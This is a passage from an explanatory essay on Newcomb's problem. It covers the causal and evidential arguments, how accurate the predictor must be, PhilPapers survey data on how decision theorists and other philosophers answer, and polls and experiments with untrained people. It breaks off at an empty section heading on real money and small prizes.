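# How training in decision theory affects answers to Newcomb's problem

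## Newcomb's problem and the two theories that answer it

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose when the outcome is uncertain. A player faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1 million or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor with a very good record forecast what the player would do. The predictor put $1 million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The player knows all this and keeps whatever the chosen boxes contain.

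William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the puzzle. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard of it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and brought it into print in 1969 in a paper called "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Two possible choices and two possible forecasts make four outcomes:

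| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing (opaque box full) | Predictor foresaw two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, by the statistician Radford Neal (2026), spells out conditions that short statements of the problem leave out. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future directly. The player has plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, and may change their mind. Only the money from this one round matters, and each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. These conditions affect how much we can learn from an answer, because someone who imagines a clairvoyant predictor, or many rounds in which a reputation for one-boxing would pay, is answering a different question.

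### The argument for two boxes and the argument for one

The case for two-boxing compares the payoffs within each column of the table. The predictor has already acted, so the player's choice can't change whether the opaque box contains the million. If it does, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box yields $1,000,000. If the opaque box is empty, taking both yields $1,000 and taking one yields nothing. The player gets $1,000 more by two-boxing in either case, and so doesn't need to know which case is real. Decision theorists say that one option dominates another when it does better in every possible state of the world. Slate illustrates this by giving the boxes glass backs and seating the player's wife behind them. She can see what is inside, and whatever she sees, she wants the player to take both.

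Dominance reasoning goes wrong in some ordinary cases, though, so the argument needs a restriction. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, describe an extortionist who will smash a driver's windshield unless the driver pays $10. If the windshield is going to end up broken, the driver is better off not having paid. The same holds if it is going to end up whole. Yet refusing to pay is foolish when a new windshield costs $1,000, because the payment settles which of those two things happens. Two-boxers therefore appeal to causal dominance: an option must do better in every state, and the player must know that the choice has no causal influence over which state is the real one. The windshield fails that test and the sealed box passes it. (Spencer and Wells, who are two-boxers, think that even causal dominance breaks down in some stranger cases, and they rest two-boxing on a link between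 rational choice and what each option would actually pay.)

The case for one-boxing treats the choice as a gamble and asks what each option is worth on average. To get an option's expected value, one multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds up the results. Here the probabilities are the ones that hold given the choice. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, a player who one-boxes has a 99% chance of finding the million, and a player who two-boxes has a 1% chance:

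- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990 = $11,000

One-boxers come out ahead by $979,000 on average. About ninety-nine in a hundred of them leave with $1 million, while about ninety-nine in a hundred two-boxers leave with $1,000.

Both arguments start from the same payoffs. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, show how the conflict between them can seem to depend on how the payoff table is drawn. If the columns stand for what the predictor foresaw, two-boxing pays more in each. If they are relabeled "predictor correct" and "predictor mistaken", two-boxing pays $1,000 in the first and $1,001,000 in the second, while one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and nothing. Neither option now dominates, so the choice depends on the probabilities. For a predictor who is right 90% of the time, Schmidtz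 and Wright calculate an expected payoff of $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. But redrawing the table can't settle the underlying question of whether a link between the choice and the contents of the box should count when the choice doesn't cause those contents.

### How accurate the predictor has to be

The expected-value argument needs much less than 99%. Call the predictor's accuracy R. One-boxing is then worth R × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − R × $1,000,000. The two are equal when

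2,000,000 × R = 1,001,000, that is, when R = 0.5005.

This calculation favours one-boxing if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, barely better than a coin toss, and two-boxing if it is below. Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) printed Nozick's comments on letters about the puzzle from readers of *Scientific American*. Many of the one-boxers among them had worked out the same cutoff. Nozick pointed out that it assumes every dollar is worth the same to the player. The cutoff would be higher for someone who valued the first $1,000 a great deal and each dollar after that rather less.

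"Accuracy" can also mean either a predictor's overall record or its record for each choice. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) gives the expected values in a more general form, with one probability that the opaque box is full given one-boxing and another given two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the first probability exceeds the second by more than 0.001. A good overall record doesn't guarantee that gap. If 90% of players one-box and a predictor forecasts one-boxing every time, the predictor is right 90% of the time, but every opaque box is full, so taking both boxes is better under either theory. Neal rules out such cases by requiring the same accuracy for players who take one box and players who take two.

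The two-boxer's calculation favors taking both boxes at any level of predictor accuracy. Let p be the player's probability that the opaque box is full. This probability is the same for both options because the choice can't change the contents. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, or p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. As Spencer and Wells prove, two-boxing is therefore worth exactly $1,000 more whatever p is.

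A player who is sure of two-boxing and trusts a 99% accurate predictor should set p, the probability that the box is full, at 0.01. Two-boxing is then worth $11,000 on both the causal and the evidential calculation, but one-boxing is worth $10,000 on the causal calculation and $990,000 on the evidential one. For this player, the two theories disagree only about the value of one-boxing, the option the player will turn down.

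How the predictor achieves its accuracy may matter to the causal calculation, even if the degree of accuracy doesn't. Neal argues that a moderately accurate predictor could exist with present technology, using statistical patterns in what sort of people choose what, and that taking both boxes is clearly right in that case. Neal thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the player's thoughts. If such a simulation is conscious, a player can't tell whether they are the person in the room or the simulation that decides how the box gets filled, and then even a causal calculation favours taking one box. This is contentious, since it depends on a particular view of consciousness, but it means that two people can disagree about the boxes because they picture different predictors.

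### Causal and evidential decision theory

Philosophers have turned each way of calculating into a general theory of rational choice. Evidential decision theory is the view that we should judge an act by how good an outcome it gives us evidence to expect, using ordinary conditional probabilities such as the probability that the box is full given that we one-box. Causal decision theory is the view that we should judge an act by what we can expect it to cause. Philosophers usually take the evidential theory to recommend one-boxing and the causal theory to recommend two-boxing.

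The causal theory grew largely out of this puzzle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, suggested replacing the conditional probability with the probability of a statement of the form "if I were to take one box, the opaque box would be full". Because the choice has no effect on the forecast, that statement is exactly as probable as the corresponding one about taking both. Expected value calculated this way favors taking both boxes, as dominance does. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978, and Lewis published his own version in 1981.

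The two theories usually lead to the same choice. Studying for an exam, for example, is evidence of passing and also helps to bring it about. The theories disagree when an act is evidence of something good but does not help to cause it. In Nozick's example, a man knows that one of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines people towards scholarship. The son would prefer an academic career, but he reasons that choosing one would be evidence that he has the gene, so he becomes a baseball player. In the comments that Gardner printed, Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", because the identity of the man's father was settled long ago. Two-boxers think that giving up $1,000 to get good news about a sealed box is the same mistake.

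Nozick also warned against relying too heavily on the parallel, since whatever makes the disease case easy and Newcomb's problem hard might be a reason to answer them differently. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, think the cases do call for different answers because a predictor models the player's decision and responds to it, while a gene does not. Under their theory, players should consider which output of their own decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. The theory recommends one-boxing but ignores correlations of the genetic kind. It is one of several theories besides the evidential one that recommend one-boxing; *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* lists half a dozen proposals. The two main camps also have dissenters. Spencer and Wells mention Ellery Eells, who argued that evidential reasoning leads to two-boxing, and Wolfgang Spohn,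 who argued that causal reasoning leads to one-boxing. An answer of "one box" is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of how someone reasoned.

The most common complaint against causal decision theory is that its followers end up poorer than one-boxers. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. Jack Spencer explains in *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 collection of essays, that they also compare players who faced the same box contents, among whom the two-boxers always leave $1,000 richer. Arif Ahmed, who edited the collection, objects to grouping players by what was in the box. He would group them by what they could regard as open to them while deliberating, which puts everyone in one group, where the one-boxers are richer on average. Neither side has to accept the other's argument, because each way of grouping players assumes one of the two theories.

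According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists can still agree that a person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, because doing so influences the prediction. They can also maintain that one-boxing is irrational at the moment of choice. A convinced two-boxer might therefore have good reason, by the standards of causal decision theory, to become someone who would take one box.

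### An even split, and then an uneven one

Nozick wrote in the 1969 paper that he had tried the problem on many friends and students. Almost all of them found it perfectly clear what to do, but they split almost evenly on the answer, and each half thought the other was just being silly. He offered this as an impression, not a survey, and in a footnote left it to psychologists to find out whether people's answers correlate with some other trait.

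According to Slate, Nozick was a lukewarm two-boxer who by the 1990s had decided that both arguments deserve some weight. He observed that even resolute two-boxers would leave the transparent box behind if it held $1 instead of $1,000, and that nearly all one-boxers would take it if it held $900,000. Neither theory predicts both shifts. Causal decision theory still recommends taking the extra $1. Evidential decision theory still recommends one-boxing when the transparent box holds $900,000, because with a 99% accurate predictor the expected payoff is $990,000, compared with $910,000 for taking both boxes. If Nozick was right about how people would respond, most of them are not applying either theory strictly, whichever answer they give when the sum is $1,000.

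Pollsters have since put the problem to much larger groups, and the split is no longer even. Most professional decision theorists say they would take both boxes, while most polls of people without training lean towards one. Learning the arguments may have moved the professionals, or people already drawn to two-boxing may be more likely to enter the field. Professionals may also better understand what the problem stipulates. If a course in decision theory does change a student's answer, a further question is whether the student would actually take both boxes with a real million at stake.

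## What decision theorists and other philosophers answer

The best figures on philosophers' answers come from two surveys that David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2009 and 2020 through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. Two-boxers outnumbered one-boxers both times, by a modest margin among philosophers in general and a wide one among decision theorists. But many of the philosophers didn't know the problem well enough to answer, and the surveys included only 31 decision theorists in 2009 and 48 in 2020.

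### How the surveys worked

For the 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers invited all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading philosophy departments (*What do philosophers believe?*, 2013). Most of these were PhD-granting departments in English-speaking countries that scored at least 1.9 in the Philosophical Gourmet Report, a ranking of departments by reputation. Sixty-two were in the United States and only seven in continental Europe. The list leans heavily towards analytic philosophy, the tradition in which Newcomb's problem developed. Of those invited, 931 (47.2%) completed the survey.

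Anyone could take the PhilPapers survey, not just the invited faculty. Bourget and Chalmers report in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* that 3,226 people took it in total, including students and people with no listed affiliation. They rely mainly on the faculty's answers because they knew exactly whom they had invited.

The survey had 30 questions, each only a few words long. The Newcomb question read, in full, "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" Respondents could "accept" or "lean toward" either answer. They could also accept both, reject both, take an intermediate or alternative view, call the question too unclear, deny that there is a fact of the matter, say they were undecided or not familiar enough with the issue, choose "other", or skip the question.

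The short question leaves out the predictor's accuracy and how the predictor achieves it, both of which can affect the answer. It also leaves unclear whether respondents should give the rational choice or what they would do, so an answer could report either. The survey's trolley question adds "what ought one do?", and a 2020 question about a machine that simulates a pleasant life adds "would you enter?", but the Newcomb question has no similar wording. A philosopher who thinks two-boxing is rational but suspects they would take only one box could honestly give either answer. Bourget and Chalmers kept the labels short because longer descriptions would have required more arbitrary choices and introduced other ambiguities.

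In October and November 2020 they repeated the survey with a much larger target group of 7,685 people. The group included regular faculty in six English-speaking countries, at philosophy departments that grant bachelor's degrees and have at least four members, along with philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Of these, 1,785 people (23%) completed the survey. The list had grown to 100 questions, and everyone was asked 40 of them, including Newcomb's problem.

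### Why the two sets of percentages do not match

PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results* give the raw 2009 counts for faculty at leading departments. Of the 931 respondents, 292 chose two boxes (31.4%), 198 chose one box (21.3%) and 441 did neither (47.4%). The largest part of that last group, 23.5% of all respondents, said they were not familiar enough with the issue. Another 13.3% were undecided and 4.7% skipped the question. Two-boxers were somewhat firmer in their answers than one-boxers. About 65% of two-boxers said they "accept" their answer rather than lean towards it, compared with 55% of one-boxers.

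The 2020 *Survey Results* on PhilPeople, PhilPapers' directory of philosophers, show 39.0% of respondents for two boxes and 31.2% for one. Both percentages are higher than in 2009, mostly because they leave out 714 respondents who skipped the question or said they were not familiar enough with it, and are based on the remaining 1,071. Those 714 were 40% of everyone who completed the survey, a larger share than for any of the other 39 main questions. Including them lowers the 2020 figures to 23.4% for two boxes and 18.7% for one.

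Comparing the 2009 figure for two-boxing, 31%, with the 2020 figures of 39% or 23% doesn't show whether two-boxing gained or lost ground, because the second survey also reached many departments that the first one didn't. A fairer comparison uses 100 departments that Bourget and Chalmers picked in 2020 by criteria close to the original ones. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post that goes through the data by subfield, reports that 470 philosophers in those departments gave a view on the problem, with 43% choosing two boxes and 28% choosing one. The 2009 figures are about 44% and 30% after excluding respondents who skipped the question or were unfamiliar with the problem. Opinion in these departments therefore barely changed over eleven years.

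A simpler way to compare groups is the two-box share, the number of two-boxers as a percentage of those who picked either option. For the 2009 faculty it is 292 ÷ (292 + 198), or 59.6%. This share is the same whether or not the survey total includes people who don't know the problem.

| Group | Base | Two boxes | One box | Two-box share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty, 2009 | 931 | 31% | 21% | 60% |
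| Decision theorists, 2009 | 31 | 61% | 26% | 70% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 39% | 31% | 56% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | 48 | 73% | 21% | 77% |
| Philosophers in comparable departments, 2020 | 470 | 43% | 28% | 61% |
| Decision theorists in comparable departments, 2020 | 22 | 73% | 23% | 76% |

This measure leaves out everyone who declined to choose, so a two-box share of 56% doesn't mean that 56% of philosophers are two-boxers. In 2020, about 31% of those who knew the problem well enough to answer gave some other response, such as being undecided, and some of them may have thought hard about it first.

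Neither survey drew a random sample, since philosophers chose whether to reply. In 2020, the share of specialists in metaphysics and epistemology was about one and a half times as large among respondents as in the target group, and women were less likely than men to respond. Reweighting the answers to correct for specialization and gender lowers the two-box share only from 55.6% to 55.0%, but it can't correct for traits that the organizers couldn't observe. People who enjoy puzzles like this one may be more willing to complete a long questionnaire about philosophy, and nobody knows how they differ from colleagues who didn't respond.

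Bourget and Chalmers also asked philosophers to guess how their colleagues would answer. The 216 members of the target group who took part put the two-box share at 60.0% on average, almost exactly the true 59.6%. Individual guesses were off by an average of 15.7 percentage points, but the errors cancelled out. Philosophers were often badly wrong about their colleagues on other questions. For example, they put support for the analytic-synthetic distinction at 50%, when it was 71%.

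### How far decision theorists differ

Of the 31 faculty respondents in 2009 who listed decision theory as an area of specialization, 19 chose two boxes, 8 chose one, and 4 did neither. Among respondents who chose, 70% of the specialists took two boxes, compared with 59% of other faculty, according to *What Philosophers Believe*, a preprint of Bourget and Chalmers's paper. With only 27 specialists choosing, this 11-point gap could easily be due to chance. Its 95% interval runs from specialists two-boxing about 6 points less often than other faculty to about 29 points more often.

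In 2020 there were 48 specialists who gave a view, of whom 73% chose two boxes and 21% chose one. To see how much weight the 73% can bear, we can treat the 48 as a random sample from a large population of similar decision theorists and calculate the standard error, which measures how much the percentage would typically vary from one such sample to another:

√(0.73 × 0.27 ÷ 48) ≈ 0.064

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 12.5 percentage points, either way, so it runs from roughly 60% to 85%. Because the whole interval is above one half, it is decent evidence that most philosophers who specialize in decision theory favor two boxes. But it is too wide to show whether the majority is three in five or five in six. The true uncertainty is larger still, because the formula is for random samples and the 48 respondents chose to take part.

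Two-boxing among specialists rose from 61% in the 2009 survey to 73% in the 2020 survey, but these figures are compatible with no change. The margin of error on this 12-point difference is about 21 points either way, and the surveys covered different departments and used different bases. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, whose author favors one-boxing and thinks decision theorists are "astonishingly wrong", suggests that the field has "gotten worse" since 2009, but notes how small the groups are.

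The evidence that specialists differ from other philosophers is better. Among 2020 respondents who gave one of the two answers, 77.3% of decision theorists chose two boxes, compared with 53.9% of everyone else, a gap of 23.4 points (95% interval roughly 10 to 36). (The rounded percentages for the 48 specialists give 78% instead of 77.3%, because of rounding and how people who endorse both answers are counted.) This is one of the larger specialist effects in the survey, close to the one for whether aesthetic value is objective, but it is far from the largest. Among philosophers of religion who took a side, 78% were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers.

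The gap between specialists and non-specialists was thus about twice as wide in 2020 as in 2009, but part of the increase comes from the non-specialists. In the departments comparable to those of 2009, about 60% of non-specialists chose two boxes, much as before, and the gap was about 16 points. Subtracting those departments from the 2020 total leaves roughly 600 philosophers, mostly in less highly ranked departments, of whom only about 52% chose two boxes. The lead for two-boxing among philosophers therefore depends a good deal on which philosophers one asks.

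Decision theorists are also more likely to take a side. Around 6% of the 48 gave an answer other than one box or two, compared with 31% of all the philosophers who gave a view. Still, ten of the 48 chose one box. That is about a fifth, a large minority for a position that specialists are sometimes said to have refuted.

The PhilPapers figures agree with those from other polls. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* covers all the polls that Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, two decision theory researchers, could find. They concluded that professional philosophers, especially specialists, tend to favor taking both boxes by a substantial but not overwhelming majority. The 2020 PhilPapers survey appears to be the latest large count of philosophers' answers.

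### Differences between subfields

*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* breaks down the answers from the comparable departments by area of specialization. The table gives the largest subfields and some others of interest. Philosophers could list several areas, so one person may appear in more than one row.

| Specialization | Number giving a view | Two boxes | One box | Two-box share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
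| Decision theory | 22 | 73% | 23% | 76% |
| Social and political philosophy | 62 | 48% | 19% | 71% |
| Philosophy of language | 100 | 47% | 25% | 65% |
| Philosophy of mind | 96 | 45% | 25% | 64% |
| Epistemology | 129 | 47% | 32% | 59% |
| Metaphysics | 123 | 44% | 32% | 58% |
| Normative ethics | 102 | 42% | 32% | 57% |
| Philosophy of cognitive science | 50 | 36% | 32% | 53% |
| Aesthetics | 14 | 21% | 29% | 43% |
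| Ancient Greek and Roman philosophy | 17 | 29% | 41% | 42% |

The five subfields with about a hundred respondents or more all have two-box shares between 57% and 65%, close to the 61% for these departments overall. Differences of that size could easily arise by chance.

One-boxers outnumbered two-boxers in only two subfields in the breakdown, ancient philosophy (seven to five) and aesthetics (four to three). One aesthetician switching to two boxes would have reversed the result in that subfield. The post tentatively suggests that these specialists answer more like the general public because they have less exposure to analytic philosophy. It also notes evidence against this explanation: specialists in the philosophy of gender, race and sexuality, who might be expected to fit the same description, chose two boxes by 54% to 23%. But there were only 13 of them, too few to settle the matter.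 With more than two dozen subfields, many of them tiny, a few will differ from the average by chance.

The high two-box share among social and political philosophers is harder to dismiss, since 42 of them chose either one box or two. Their field has no special connection to the puzzle, yet their share is within a few points of the decision theorists'. Chance may explain some of this, as the 95% interval for their share runs from about 58% to 85%. The few social and political philosophers who know the puzzle may also not be typical of their field. Either way, a high two-box share alone is weak evidence that a group has had training in decision theory.

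Some groups defined by their opinions rather than their specialisms did favor one-boxing. In the 2020 data, one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers by 84 to 67 among communitarians, who give the community a central place in political philosophy, and by 112 to 100 among virtue ethicists, who base ethics on good character. These two results were picked from a long list of comparisons, so they warrant some suspicion. In the 2009 data, Bourget and Chalmers looked for clusters of opinions that tend to go together and found five that were fairly easy to interpret, such as one built around the rejection of a naturalistic worldview. Two-boxing fell outside these five, in a weaker cluster with support for classical logic and the view that standards for knowledge don't shift with context. Bourget and Chalmers could not say what held that cluster together.

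### Who counts as a specialist

A specialist in these surveys is anyone who listed decision theory as one of their areas. Respondents in 2009 could list up to six areas, so a philosopher who had spent a career on causal decision theory counted the same as one who listed decision theory fifth. Bourget and Chalmers did not check the listed areas against what people had published. In 2009 they also offered the philosophy of probability, a neighboring field, as a separate area, and 19 faculty respondents chose it.

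The label also leaves out some philosophers who have studied decision theory. A philosopher who teaches Newcomb's problem every year but works mainly on ethics counts as a non-specialist, as does one who took a graduate course in decision theory and then moved to another area. The 2020 percentages exclude anyone who said they were not familiar enough with the problem, so most of the non-specialists in them have probably met at least the basic arguments. The 23-point gap is therefore between people with a lot of exposure to decision theory and people who mostly have some, rather than between people with training and people with none.

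The surveys' target group came only from philosophy departments, so it left out many people who use decision theory for a living, such as economists who model choice under uncertainty, statisticians who use expected losses to choose between procedures, and computer scientists who design programs that maximize expected reward. Their training usually concerns how to calculate and maximize expected value, and much of it never touches the dispute between the causal and evidential theories, so there is little reason to assume that they would answer as the 48 did. The target group also left out researchers at independent institutes, such as the one where Yudkowsky and Soares worked. Their functional decision theory recommends one-boxing. The claim that most decision theorists take both boxes is therefore based on a few dozen members of philosophy departments who named decision theory among their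 specialisms and chose to fill in a questionnaire.

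## What people without training choose

Polls and experiments with the public usually find more one-boxers than two-boxers. The majority ranges from overwhelming to slight, and some of the latest experiments find no majority. Part of this variation is chance, because several samples are tiny. Much of the rest seems to depend on how the researchers described the predictor, how large the prizes were, and what people had to work out before choosing.

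"Without training" describes these samples only loosely. Most probably include a few people who had seen the problem before, and one consists of magazine readers who had seen both arguments in print. But few members of the public have studied decision theory, so the samples represent untrained people reasonably well.

### Letters to a magazine

The oldest figures come from the readers' letters that Nozick discussed in Gardner's 1974 column in *Scientific American*. Of the first 148 from readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favored taking one box and 37 favored taking both, so 29% of those who took a side were two-boxers. The other 22 took neither side: 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five recommended some form of cheating, and four argued that such a predictor could not exist.

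*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* gives a different count, in which 483 of 652 readers (74%) chose one box and the rest chose two. These numbers do not appear in the 1974 column, where the closest match is Nozick's remark that he had been invited to read "more than 650 pages of letters". The larger count also has no category for readers who rejected the problem, although about one in seven did in Nozick's count of 148. It may come from a later tally, but Nozick's count is safer to use because he gave it himself. The choice makes little difference here, since the two-box share in the larger count is 26%.

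These letters are useful because they gave reasons, but their writers are not typical of the public. They chose to write to a magazine about a puzzle, and they included physicists, an economist and a political scientist. Many one-boxers answered the dominance argument by saying that the predictor would have foreseen which players would find it convincing. Robert Heppe of Fairfax, Virginia, thought the situation was equivalent to one in which the player moves first and in the open. Several readers suggested that if such a predictor existed, we might have to accept backward causation, in which a later event causes an earlier one. Others said their answer would depend on whether the predictor acted before or after they had started thinking about the problem.

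The two-boxers also had mixed motives. Isaac Asimov said he would take both boxes as a vote for free will, a reason that does not depend on causal decision theory, and he expected to find the opaque one empty.

### Two small experiments

MacCrimmon and Larsson ran the first controlled study in 1979, according to *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*. Of their 19 participants, 17 chose one box and two (11%) chose both. With so few people, the 95% interval for the two-box share runs from about 3% to 31%. It was unclear whether the participants understood that their choice had no effect on the prediction. If they thought it did, one-boxing was the right answer under either theory.

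In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried to rule out that interpretation. Their predictor was a fictitious computer program that worked from a database compiled in advance. Neal quotes their description of its record, in which 92% of the people who took only the second box had found the prize in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. Participants therefore knew that the program was a good but fallible predictor. Of the 40 participants, 26 chose one box and 14 chose both (35%, with a 95% interval of about 22% to 50%).

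Shafir and Tversky held that without backward causation there are no grounds for one-boxing, so they needed another explanation for why 65% did it. They proposed "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they had a magical belief that they would not endorse if asked. This explanation assumes that two-boxing is correct. An evidential decision theorist would say that the difference between 92% and 17% was an excellent reason to take one box, and that people could act on it without any magical thinking.

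### Two large polls

In a 2016 poll by the Guardian newspaper, 53.5% of more than 31,000 respondents chose one box and 46.5% chose two, according to Yost and Mebius in *The obvious problem that no one can agree on*, a video for the science channel Veritasium. Veritasium also polled its own audience and received more than 24,000 responses, about two-thirds of them for one box.

The two-box shares, 46.5% and 33%, are about 13 points apart, while the margin of error from chance alone is less than one percentage point with samples this large. Respondents were self-selected in both cases, and a newspaper's readers may differ from people who watch videos about mathematics and physics. The choice of audience can greatly affect the result. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports that readers of Less Wrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest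 in the problem, chose one box by 726 to 78 in a 2012 survey.

A large poll also can't show how its respondents understood the problem. Mebius, who takes both boxes, says in the video that one box would be the choice if it could change the past, if the game had repeated rounds, or if the player could commit before the prediction. Some respondents may have assumed one of these conditions.

### Two experiments with opposite results

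*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* set out to test larger samples and check that participants had understood the story. Both of its experiments replaced the boxes with a game show in which the host offers the contestant $1,000. Before the show, a machine predicted whether the contestant would take the money. If it predicted a refusal, $1 million went into the contestant's bank account; otherwise nothing did. The contestant can't check the account, and the machine has made 2 million predictions without a mistake. Taking the $1,000 corresponds to two-boxing and refusing it to one-boxing.

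For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 343 US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Before choosing, participants had to say what they would receive if the machine had correctly predicted that they would refuse the $1,000, and what they would receive if it had correctly predicted that they would take it. Of the 99 participants whose answers the researchers kept, 84 refused the $1,000 and 15 took it, a two-box share of 15% (95% interval about 9% to 24%).

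In the second experiment most people took the money. The researchers made three changes:

- They added a sentence explaining that the machine collects information about contestants before they arrive and uses it to predict what they will do.
- They asked four questions about the payoffs instead of two, in order to cover the cases in which the machine turns out to be wrong.
- They recruited 320 US residents through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, instead of Mechanical Turk.

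Of the 92 participants who remained, 61 took the $1,000 and 31 refused it, so 66% two-boxed (95% interval about 56% to 75%). That share had risen by 51 points (95% interval about 39 to 63), which is more than chance can explain.

The researchers made the three changes together, so the results can't show which of them mattered. Any one of them could have produced the whole increase, or two of them may work only in combination. For example, the added sentence may have no effect on readers who never think about the machine's mistakes. Separating the effects would require randomly assigning people to eight groups, one for each combination of old or new wording, questions and website. With 92 usable answers per group and the same rate of exclusions, the study would need roughly 2,500 recruits.

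Both experiments also tested for future bias, the preference for having good things in the future and bad things in the past. The researchers expected two-boxers to show more of it, since they argue that the contents of the box are already settled. Participants imagined waking up unsure whether they had already taken a pill with pleasant or painful side effects or still had to take it. Two-boxers were no more future-biased than one-boxers in either experiment (40% against 36% in the first, 38% against 42% in the second). A general lack of interest in the past does not seem to be what leads untrained people to two-box.

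### What the exclusions do to these results

The researchers excluded 244 of the 343 recruits in the first experiment and 228 of the 320 in the second, 71% both times. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check, didn't follow the instructions, or got any comprehension question wrong. Four of those questions were about the pill, a separate story from the game show, so some people who understood the game show will have been excluded for a wrong answer about the pill.

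Strict checks help by screening out people who guess. Each question offered four answers, so someone guessing at random had a 1 in 16 chance of passing the two payoff questions in the first experiment and a 1 in 256 chance of passing the four in the second. The people who remained had almost certainly read the story carefully.

The participants whose answers were analyzed are a minority of those recruited, and we don't know what the others would have chosen after a proper explanation. In the second experiment, the two-box share among all 320 recruits would have been 19% if none of the excluded people had taken the $1,000, and 90% if all of them had. The same calculation for the first experiment gives a range from 4% to 76%. These assumptions are extreme, but they show that neither experiment can establish what a majority of the public thinks. The other polls also counted everyone's answers,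 including those of people who had misread the problem, so their results aren't directly comparable.

The checks could have helped cause the reversal. Some participants may have been unable to take seriously the idea that a machine with 2 million correct predictions might be wrong about them. They would be likely to one-box, and more likely to get the two extra questions wrong, because those ask what happens when the machine errs. The second experiment would then have excluded one-boxers whom the first had kept, and the two-box share would have risen without any change in people's preferences. A breakdown of the excluded participants' choices would help test this.

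### Does a hidden belief in causation explain one-boxing?

The researchers think most untrained one-boxers tacitly treat the choice as a cause of what is in the account. They suggest that people follow a rule of thumb of treating two very strongly correlated things as causally connected. A person could do this and still deny believing in backward causation if asked directly. According to this explanation, the four questions in the second experiment stopped people from relying on the rule by drawing attention to cases in which the contents don't match the choice.

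Philosophers have described the same temptation. In *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, Slezak (2005) cites Ellery Eells's view that much of our ordinary reasoning presupposes a causal explanation for any high correlation. Slezak also cites Phyllis McKay, who thinks that a sufficiently impressive record could undermine a player's belief that the choice has no influence, or lead the player to suspect clever cheating. The rule of thumb makes sense in ordinary life, where a machine that had been right 2 million times would be good evidence of a hidden mechanism.

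It also takes very little doubt to tip the balance. The philosopher Dilip Ninan, whom *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* cites, argues that anyone facing the problem should give at least some small probability to the choice having an effect. Call that probability c, and suppose that if there is an effect, it is complete, so that one-boxing fills the box and two-boxing empties it. One-boxing is then better by $999,000 with probability c, and worse by $1,000 with probability 1 − c. Its average advantage is

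999,000 × c − 1,000 × (1 − c) = 1,000,000 × c − 1,000,

which is positive whenever c is greater than 0.001. A player who gives the causal story better than a one in a thousand chance should therefore take one box, even by the standards of causal decision theory.

Shafir and Tversky's experiment is a problem for the tacit-causation account. Their program worked from data collected beforehand, which rules out backward causation about as clearly as the added sentence does, yet 65% of their participants still took one box. The researchers who added the sentence accept this, and therefore think their four comprehension questions had more effect than the sentence, because no earlier study had drawn attention to the predictor's possible mistakes.

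That claim doesn't fit Shafir and Tversky's wording very well. Their participants read that 92% of one-boxers and 17% of two-boxers had found the prize, so they could see that the program made mistakes in both directions. If awareness of mistakes is enough to stop people from treating the choice as a cause, more of them should have taken both boxes. The explanation could still hold if reading a percentage is different from working out what one would be paid in each case. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it. The two studies also differ in their participants and in how they presented the choice.

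Neither experiment asked participants whether they thought their choice affected the money, which is a further weakness. The comprehension questions were about payoffs, so someone who answered them all correctly could have one-boxed because they believed the choice had some influence, or because they thought the correlation mattered even without any influence. The second person is reasoning as evidential decision theory recommends, but we cannot distinguish the two from the data.

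If the four questions did produce the change, a simpler explanation is that they worked partly as a short lesson in the case for two-boxing. The two questions in the first experiment cover the cases in which the machine is right, where refusing leaves a person with $1 million and taking leaves them with $1,000. One-boxers point to these cases. The other two questions complete the payoff table, and the dominance argument compares the two choices in each column of that table. People who have just worked out all four payoffs are close to making that argument, whatever they believed about causes beforehand.

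### Real money and small prizes

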